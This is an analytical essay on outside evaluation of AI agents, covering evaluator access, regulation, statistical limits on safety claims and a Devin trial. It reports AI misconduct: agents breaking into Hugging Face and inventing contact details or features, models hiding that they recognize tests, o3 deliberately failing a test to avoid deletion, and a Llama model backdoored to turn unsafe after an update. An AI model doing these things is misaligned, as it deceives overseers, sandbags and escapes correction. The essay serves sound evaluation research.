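3. Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. Redactions should have a time limit and protect only critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
4. Companies should not retaliate over reasonable methods or unflattering findings. Evaluators should also have funding that would survive such findings.
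5. Evaluators should get access equivalent to that of the company's own highly privileged employees, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

Anthropic's stated reason for its November redactions might satisfy the third condition, since the letter allows companies to protect intellectual property. A time limit would make the condition much stronger. If Anthropic had to release the hidden estimates after, say, two years, they would probably be of little use to competitors, and outsiders could check whether METR had judged them well.

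Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need to work inside companies because a test of the final checkpoint comes too late. It points out that a model can cause harm inside the company long before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, which a test of the model doesn't cover. Models also increasingly recognize tests and may behave better during them. Apollo Research (2026) had already argued in May that this weakens black-box results and makes white-box access necessary.

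Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the conclusion. Its argument about timing is still sound, because testing the finished product can't prevent an internal incident. The argument also applies after release, because an evaluator who studies training and leaves on launch day won't see a prompt edit made two weeks later.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that placing evaluators inside a company may achieve little if they lack the necessary access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

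### Depending on the company's goodwill

Torchbearer Community, which campaigns on AI risk, objects that evaluators depend on AI companies for access, timing and the terms of nondisclosure agreements, and that they have close personal ties to people at those companies. Its co-founder Gabriel Alfour argues that even a trustworthy warning matters only if someone is required to act on it.

Some direct evidence supports these concerns. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies, according to Bot Mutiny. One member of its team at Anthropic had turned down a job offer from the company. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work, but such conflicts will keep arising in a field with few qualified people.

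METR has nevertheless published sharp criticism of a company whose cooperation it needs. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had surveyed its staff on their use of the model and counted one missing answer as negative. METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low, and it expected Anthropic to revise the report.

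Money is probably a smaller problem for METR than access. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can survive without any one company's support. But donors can't give it access to Anthropic's internal data. AI companies also supply the free access and tokens that METR uses in its evaluations, research and engineering.

### When a company has to cooperate

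The European Union's AI Act is the strongest existing alternative to voluntary access. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models and reduce serious risks. It also gives the European Commission power to demand documents, require access to a model, and either evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Act sets August 2026 as the start date for these powers and backs them with fines.

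Signing a Code of Practice is one way for companies to show that they comply. The Code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but Charnock and colleagues complain that it doesn't specify what this means in practice. Appropriate access may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, which they interpret as corresponding to AL1, AL2 and AL3. Their interpretation would allow a company to argue in some cases that black-box access with hardly any information was enough.

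Signatories to the Code also agree not to take legal or technical action against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing findings. Evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service or misuse people's data, and must follow the company's published disclosure procedure. This protection resembles the legal and technical safe harbors that researchers proposed in 2024, but it appears to cover only evaluators who get access under the Code, not everyone with a customer account.

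In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used its general powers over unfair and deceptive business practices to subpoena Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

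A subpoena can force a company to hand over records it wouldn't show an invited evaluator, and the company can't end the inquiry by withdrawing from a pilot. But the FTC is looking for violations of the law, and it generally keeps what it collects confidential during an investigation, so other evaluators may learn nothing for years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read METR's report without the redactions.

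Government review can be voluntary in practice too. When the White House considered reviewing models before release, a piece in Tech Policy Press objected that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight, especially if the companies under review help design it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed making much of the voluntary system compulsory. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside frontier laboratories. Under the plan, the government could block risky training, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The objection has some force, because large companies can afford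 such rules more easily than small competitors. But compulsory access would at least stop a company from ending an evaluation whenever it became inconvenient.

The FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, could also create steady demand for outside evaluators. A commentary in Fortune (2026) predicts that independent verification would become its own field, with auditors and eventually insurers. Amodei's main proposals and the EU's rules for the most capable models focus on the companies that build those models, but an agent can also go wrong in a harness that another company wrote.

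### Agents from smaller vendors

Safety testing still depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Miriam Vogel, head of the nonprofit EqualAI, told Axios that most people encounter AI through banks, social media platforms, news organizations and other businesses that use AI rather than build it. Those businesses have mostly stayed outside the new agreements, which focus on a few frontier developers.

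The gap is especially large for agents, because most agent developers build on another company's model. An evaluator invited by Anthropic may learn a lot about Claude without seeing the instructions, tools and approval rules that a small company has added to turn it into an agent.

A ten-person firm that sells the price-comparison agent from the first section and runs it on Claude could give an outside evaluator its harness code, its system prompt and a log of every change it has made. It couldn't provide Anthropic's records of changes to the safety classifiers or serving software, because it wouldn't have them. If the agent started choosing the wrong supplier in May, the evaluator could rule out the firm's recorded changes and still not know whether Anthropic had changed something.

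Model makers could close much of this gap by giving business customers a dated log of changes to the served model and letting them share it with an evaluator. That would cost far less than hosting outside evaluators at every small vendor. The firm could help by keeping an old version of its harness running for a few months and naming someone to answer questions.

Academics, journalists and consumer groups rarely get invitations. The new embedded projects mainly concern dangerous capabilities and loss of control, so someone who wants to know whether a shopping agent favors certain brands will probably have to test it as a customer. The letter's signatories describe embedded evaluation as a complement to broader access for independent researchers, and ask companies to expand both.

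## Which claims can an outside evaluator defend?

An outside evaluator with a saved transcript can defend the claim that a closed agent failed in a certain way on a certain date. Defending the claim that the agent is safe takes far more evidence, much of which the vendor holds. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) advises policymakers to ask what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Its main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score shows that a model can answer questions like these, but some developers have presented it as proof of graduate-level scientific reasoning, which would need much broader evidence.

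People stretch the results of agent tests in the same way. The table lists seven kinds of claim, roughly from easiest to hardest to defend. The last column uses made-up results for the price-comparison agent.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Commonest overreach | Defensible wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failure occurred | One complete record, with the date and reported version | "The agent does this" | "On May 4 the agent ordered the wrong item. The transcript is attached." |
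| It occurs at some rate | Many runs on tasks drawn from a defined group | Applying the rate to all users and tasks | "It failed 40 of 200 tasks drawn at random from our list (95% interval: 15% to 26%)." |
| One agent beats another | The same tasks, weeks and grading for both | Ranking agents on a handful of tasks | "In May, A completed 15 percentage points more of our tasks than B, give or take 9." |
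| An agent has changed | The same inputs before and after, and a statistical test | "It got worse" | "Responses to our 25 prompts changed between May and June by more than chance would explain." |
| A given cause explains the change | A test that varies only that cause, or the vendor's records | Inferring the cause from the timing | "The change followed the May 20 release. We don't know whether the release caused it." |
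| A failure does not occur | Many runs without a failure, and an upper bound | "The agent never does this" | "We saw no failures in 300 runs, so the rate on such tasks was probably below 1%." |
| The product is safe | A list of harms, a limit for each, attack tests and vendor records | Treating one passed test as approval | "In May the agent stayed within our limits for these four harms. We did not test others." |

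### A failure, a rate and a ranking

A single run can establish that something happened. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) told an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple's decision came ten days later. People had to step in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules, the team's own approval step or a software crash. The logs also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's review form instead of asking for one. The run showed that an agent could publish an app and could make up contact details, but it provides very little evidence of how often either would happen again.

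Other people may be unable to reproduce a rare failure even if the original report was correct. If an agent fails in 1% of runs, there is a 37% chance that it won't fail in 100 more. A vendor that sees no failures in 100 runs hasn't refuted the report, so the evaluator needs a complete record of the first failure.

A misbehavior rate applies only to the tasks and period it was measured on. OpenAI researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving users about tool use, in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four model releases. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the typical rate varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next. OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during those periods, so the models alone may not explain the variation. But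 customers experienced it whatever the cause, and an evaluator who measured a rate in the first week couldn't assume that it still held in the sixth.

An evaluator who wants to claim that one agent beats another should look at the tasks where their results differ. Suppose agent A completes 16 of 20 tasks and agent B completes 13 of the same 20. If A alone succeeded on five tasks and B alone on two, only those seven tasks separate them. Two equally good agents would split seven such tasks 5–2 or more unevenly about 45% of the time, so this result is hardly any evidence that A is better. Kapoor and colleagues say that small real-world trials like theirs can't cleanly rank agents, because one agent's results may vary more from run to run than two agents' results differ.

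### A change and its cause

The detection methods described earlier can support the claim that an agent's responses have changed. To claim that the agent has become worse, an evaluator also needs tasks with an agreed standard of success.

Outside evaluators can seldom defend a claim about what caused a difference in an agent's behavior, because they can't change one hidden part of the product while keeping the others fixed. For example, Anthropic could remove the line about brevity from Claude Code's system prompt and rerun its tests, but its customers couldn't. The researcher who found different refusal rates through two ways of accessing the same Gemini model was therefore right not to name a cause.

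An outside evaluator can sometimes defend a claim about what caused an agent's decline if customers control the suspected cause. After Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March 2026, users who could switch the setting back could have run the same tasks at both levels on the same day. Consistently worse results at the lower level would have been good evidence that the new default explained at least part of the decline.

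### Three hundred runs without a failure

Suppose an evaluator runs 300 independent tests of whether a shopping agent sends a customer's address to a stranger, and it never does. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If an agent completes 300 runs without failing, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 1%, or 3 divided by the number of runs. The Wilson interval gives a slightly higher limit, 1.3%, because it allows for error in both directions. A failure rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures in a million similar uses. The true number may be zero, but 300 runs are too few to distinguish zero from several thousand.

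Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a failure, and lowering it to 0.01% would take about 30,000. Even OpenAI has trouble running enough tests to find the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million (the chance is about 10%).

The bound also covers only the version and mix of tasks in the test. If 30 of the 300 tasks involved a payment, the upper bound for payment tasks is about 10%, not 1%. If the grader detects only 80% of failures, the overall bound rises to about 1.2%. The calculation assumes the tasks are a random sample of ordinary use, but an attacker will search for wording that works, so an agent that ignored 300 hostile pages may still obey another one every time it reads it.

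To say that a product is safe, someone has to combine many bounds like this with judgments about which harms matter and how much risk is acceptable. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage. Anthropic had divided the case into smaller claims, for example that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found some of the supporting claims weak. It could judge the overall risk partly because Anthropic had given it information that customers can't see. An uninvited evaluator should normally report only the harms it tested and the bounds it found.

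### Why a good result may not survive an update

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, proved that no amount of black-box testing can guarantee that a model will still behave well after an update to its weights. They count a model as well behaved if it never gives a forbidden answer to any question on a list. An evaluator can check the current model by asking every question on the list, but the proof concerns the model after a gradient step, which is one small adjustment that makes the model fit some training examples better.

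Two models can give identical answers to every question and still learn different things from the same example. For instance, a model that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another returns six times its input whether the weights are 1 and 6 or 2 and 3, so no test of its outputs can tell the two versions apart. Suppose each version is trained for one step on an example with input 1 and target output 5, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1. The first version then multiplies its input by 2.36 and the second by 4.76.

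Bakman and colleagues multiply the weights of one layer in a network by a matrix *A* and those of the next layer by its inverse, *A*⁻¹. The two matrices cancel out, so the model's answers stay the same, but they change how training affects the model. With the right *A*, a single training step on harmless data makes the model give a forbidden answer.

The theorem's main assumptions are that the update is a gradient step on the weights, that the network has many more weights than its current behavior requires, and that the weights happen to be arranged in this dangerous way. It shows that such models can exist, but not that a typical update is likely to make a model misbehave.

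Bakman and colleagues also built working examples with a different method, training a small Llama model to behave well until someone updated it. Before the update, the model responded safely to 95% of the 500 harmful requests in the AdvBench test. After one training step on 32 ordinary instruction examples, this fell to 9%, while an untampered copy stayed at 97%. When the update used school math problems instead, the tampered model still scored 92%, so not every kind of data triggered the unsafe behavior. They don't claim that ordinary training produces models like this.

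The theorem rules out a guarantee given before an update, but it doesn't prevent an evaluator from testing the new version afterward. The theorem doesn't cover a new system prompt, router or filter. The earlier test result doesn't cover those changes either, because the evaluator never tested the new combination.

### From the model to the product

A result can also fail to carry over from a model to an agent built on it, even if nobody updates anything. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write deployed behavior as

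*B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*)

where *M* is the model, *S* is everything built around it, and *C* is the context, such as who uses it and who supervises it. Their example is a pair of medical products with the same model. One answers a question about a drug interaction immediately. The other first has to ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies. A test of the model alone gives both products the same score.

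The same harness can affect models differently, so evaluators can't measure its effect on one model and apply the same adjustment to others. The team gave three models the same 15 prompts under four different system prompts, and two outside raters scored the 180 responses without knowing which system prompt had produced them. A system prompt that told the model to help users verify its answers raised Claude Opus 4.7's score for doing so from 0.42 to 2.00 on a scale from 0 to 2, while GPT-4o's score stayed at 0.33.

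The experiment was small and varied only a system prompt, while an agent's harness also includes tools, memory and permissions. Still, one clear counterexample is enough to show that a harness's effect on one model doesn't reliably predict its effect on another.

### When the agent recognizes the test

Many models can detect that they are being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real ChatGPT traffic. Many tests were recognizable from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) also found that frontier models did much better than chance at detecting tests.

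Transcripts often don't show that a model has recognized an evaluation. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. An evaluator who searches transcripts for remarks such as "this looks like a test" would therefore miss most cases.

Recognizing a test doesn't always change a model's behavior. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews mixed evidence. In one study of open-weight reasoning models, the models' statements that they were being tested had only a limited effect on their behavior. In another, such statements made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. In experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, reasoning about being tested made models less likely to take covert actions. According to *A Model Organism for Studying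 Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), models that learned about evaluations in training may also act more safely without mentioning a test.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, work out which claims about a model still hold when it behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use. They subtract the rate of a behavior in ordinary use from its rate in tests. In their hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs and 25% of runs in ordinary use, so the difference is −20 percentage points. A vendor with a limit of 10% would approve the model on its test results, and running more of the same tests wouldn't reveal that its real rate is over the limit.

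A recorded failure is still valid evidence if the agent recognized the test, because the failure happened either way. An upper bound on the failure rate also holds if the test made failure more likely than ordinary use would. A claim that a failure is rare is much weaker, especially for deception, because a model disposed to hide deception would be most likely to do so in a test. Low scores on tests of dangerous abilities are also doubtful. O'Brien describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model deliberately failed a chemistry test after seeing a note that high-scoring models would be deleted.

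Sometimes an evaluator does best to draw no conclusion. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* reports that Apollo Research couldn't get meaningful results from one Anthropic model because the model recognized tests too often. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this problem "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument".

One advantage for uninvited evaluators is that they can use an ordinary account and give the agent realistic work. They can also run the same tasks in two versions, one that looks like a test and one that doesn't, and report the difference. For chatbots, they can start from real conversations. Williams and colleagues had new models answer 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates of misbehavior rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's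 recent private data. That is good enough for a rough estimate, but nobody has validated a similar public source for agents.

### Three successes in twenty tasks

Devin is a coding agent from Cognition that takes requests through Slack and works in its own computing environment. The AI company Answer.AI described its trial of Devin in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (January 2025). The team counted 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 inconclusive results in 20 tasks.

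The numbers match the detailed table at the end of the post, but some of the classifications are debatable. The tester counted one research task as a success even though Devin's code was "not 100% correct", because the general idea was what he needed. One task marked inconclusive was impossible, since the hosting service didn't support what the team had asked for. Devin spent over a day on it and invented features that didn't exist. A strict grader could have counted two successes, and a very generous one six.

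At the time, the trial was strong evidence that particular failures had occurred. It also supported a success rate of 3 in 20, or 15%, on these tasks. If the tasks had been a random sample of a larger body of work, the 95% interval would have run from about 5% to 36%. But the team chose them from its own projects, and some followed from earlier failures. At least six involved nbdev or FastHTML, which Answer.AI uses in its own work, and Devin failed all six. A company using more common software might have seen a higher success rate.

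The trial was better evidence against the impression that Cognition's demonstration videos gave than against the company's published benchmark score. Cognition had reported that Devin could resolve 13.86% of a set of real software problems, which is also a low rate, so the trial's result did not contradict it. The trial also did not support ranking Devin against Cursor, a coding tool that lets the programmer steer more closely. The team preferred Cursor and finished one of the failed tasks with it, but didn't run all 20 tasks on both products.

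News coverage claimed more than the evidence supported. In *Blame Devin*, Tangermann reported the 3 successes in 20 tasks as "a meager success rate of just 15 percent" and called the agent "astonishingly bad at its job". Both statements omit that the tasks were one company's.

Another trial from the same period supports the same conclusion. In *Testing Devin* (2024), an engineer at Liquid AI reported one full success and one partial success in ten tasks. By April 2025 the same engineer thought Devin was worth $500 a month and compared it to having three to five interns, but still complained that it failed when tasks got slightly more complex (*Thoughts on Devin After Four Months* (2025)). The product may have improved, or the engineer may have learned which tasks to give it, and the posts don't show which.

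Devin has changed a great deal since then. VentureBeat's *Devin 2.0 is here* reports that the starting price fell from $500 to $20 a month and that it was unclear which model powered the new version. Cognition later rebuilt the agent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reported a 12% improvement on its own tests. It called a later release, Devin 2.2, its most important update to the product since launch. The release notes from Cognition (2026) run to November 16, 2026. By July, users could choose among different capabilities, speeds and modes, so "Devin" no longer refers to a single configuration.

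As of December 2026, the trial still supports the claim that Devin failed at these tasks around the end of 2024. It can't show how often Devin succeeds today or how much the agent has improved. Someone could give the current product similar tasks, but the post describes most of the original tasks only briefly, names no version, and gives no scoring rule. A difference in results could come from the prompts or the grading as easily as from the agent.

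### A reporting template

Answer.AI's Devin trial would have been much easier to use later if the original post had included a few more lines. The template below lists what an evaluator should report, using that trial as an example.

| Field | What to report | The Devin trial |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One sentence, limited to what the test covered | Devin "rarely worked" |
| Product | Product name, plan and every version label shown | Devin, no version |
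| Access route | App, API or special access, and the type of account | Slack and a web interface |
| Dates | First and last run, with the time of each run in the data | About a month, published January 8, 2025 |
| Settings | Model choice, reasoning effort, tools, memory and permissions | Not reported |
| Tasks | Full prompts, and how the evaluator chose them | 20 short descriptions from the team's own work |
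| Runs | Number per task, with all results and costs | No repeat runs reported |
| Grading | The rule for success, set before the first run | The team's judgment |
| Exclusions | Dropped runs, unclear results and human help | Three inconclusive results, some help described |
| Conflicts of interest | Funding, free access, competing products and the vendor's rights over the text | None stated |
| Voiding events | Changes after which readers should stop relying on the result | None listed |

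Vishwarupe and colleagues ask for many of the same details in their protocol for models that recognize tests, partly to guard against silent updates and selective reporting. In a separate template for deployed systems, they accept "not measured" as an answer, because readers can then see what a claim doesn't cover. Kapoor and colleagues want evaluators to publish their logs and explain every human intervention. An invited evaluator should also say whether the vendor redacted evidence that affected the conclusion.

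The last row matters most for a product that changes silently. For the price-comparison agent, a new model, a new default setting, a change to the harness, or a redesign of a supplier's website might void the claim. The vendor may not announce these changes, so the evaluator can also set an expiry date and run a small set of probes every week until then. For example, the evaluator could state that the reported failure rate holds until August 1 or until the probes detect a change, whichever comes first.

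An event that voids some claims can leave others intact. If the vendor replaces the model in June, the failure rate measured in May no longer describes the current product, and neither does an upper bound on that rate calculated from 300 runs without a failure. The transcript from May 4 is still evidence of what the agent did that day, which a customer who lost money then may need.

### Whether claims this narrow are useful

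A buyer wants to know whether to buy the agent, and a regulator may have to decide whether to allow it. Either could fairly object that "no failures in 300 runs in May" doesn't answer their question.

But a buyer can do more with that sentence than with "the agent is reliable". Suppose a firm places 2,000 orders a month and a wrong order costs it $50. If its orders resemble the ones in the test, a 1% upper bound means up to about 20 wrong orders a month, which would cost $1,000. The firm can compare this with the wages it would save. It can also have an employee approve every order above a certain price, which limits the damage if the bound turns out to be wrong.

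Regulators and other authorities can often act on an even simpler claim, that an agent did something once. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their app four weeks before publishing their results, because agents might soon submit apps in large numbers. Apple didn't need a success rate to start preparing for spam. A single documented failure can also justify an investigation, and the investigators can demand the vendor's logs.

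Broad claims can also lead regulators to the wrong decision. Salaudeen and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act uses benchmark performance to classify AI risk. If a benchmark doesn't measure what matters for safety, officials may trust a dangerous system or restrict a harmless one. They suggest that developers in critical fields such as healthcare should have to state, before release, which claims their tests support and why. This would shift more of the work to the company, which knows the product best.

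The objection is strongest when someone needs a yes-or-no answer. An evaluator can estimate that an agent fails in fewer than 1% of cases, but somebody else has to decide whether that rate is acceptable, and for a medical agent it may not be. The estimate may also arrive too late if the vendor updates the product every week. A large customer can reduce that problem by requiring advance notice of changes in its contract and rerunning the published tasks, along with some of its own, before accepting each new version.
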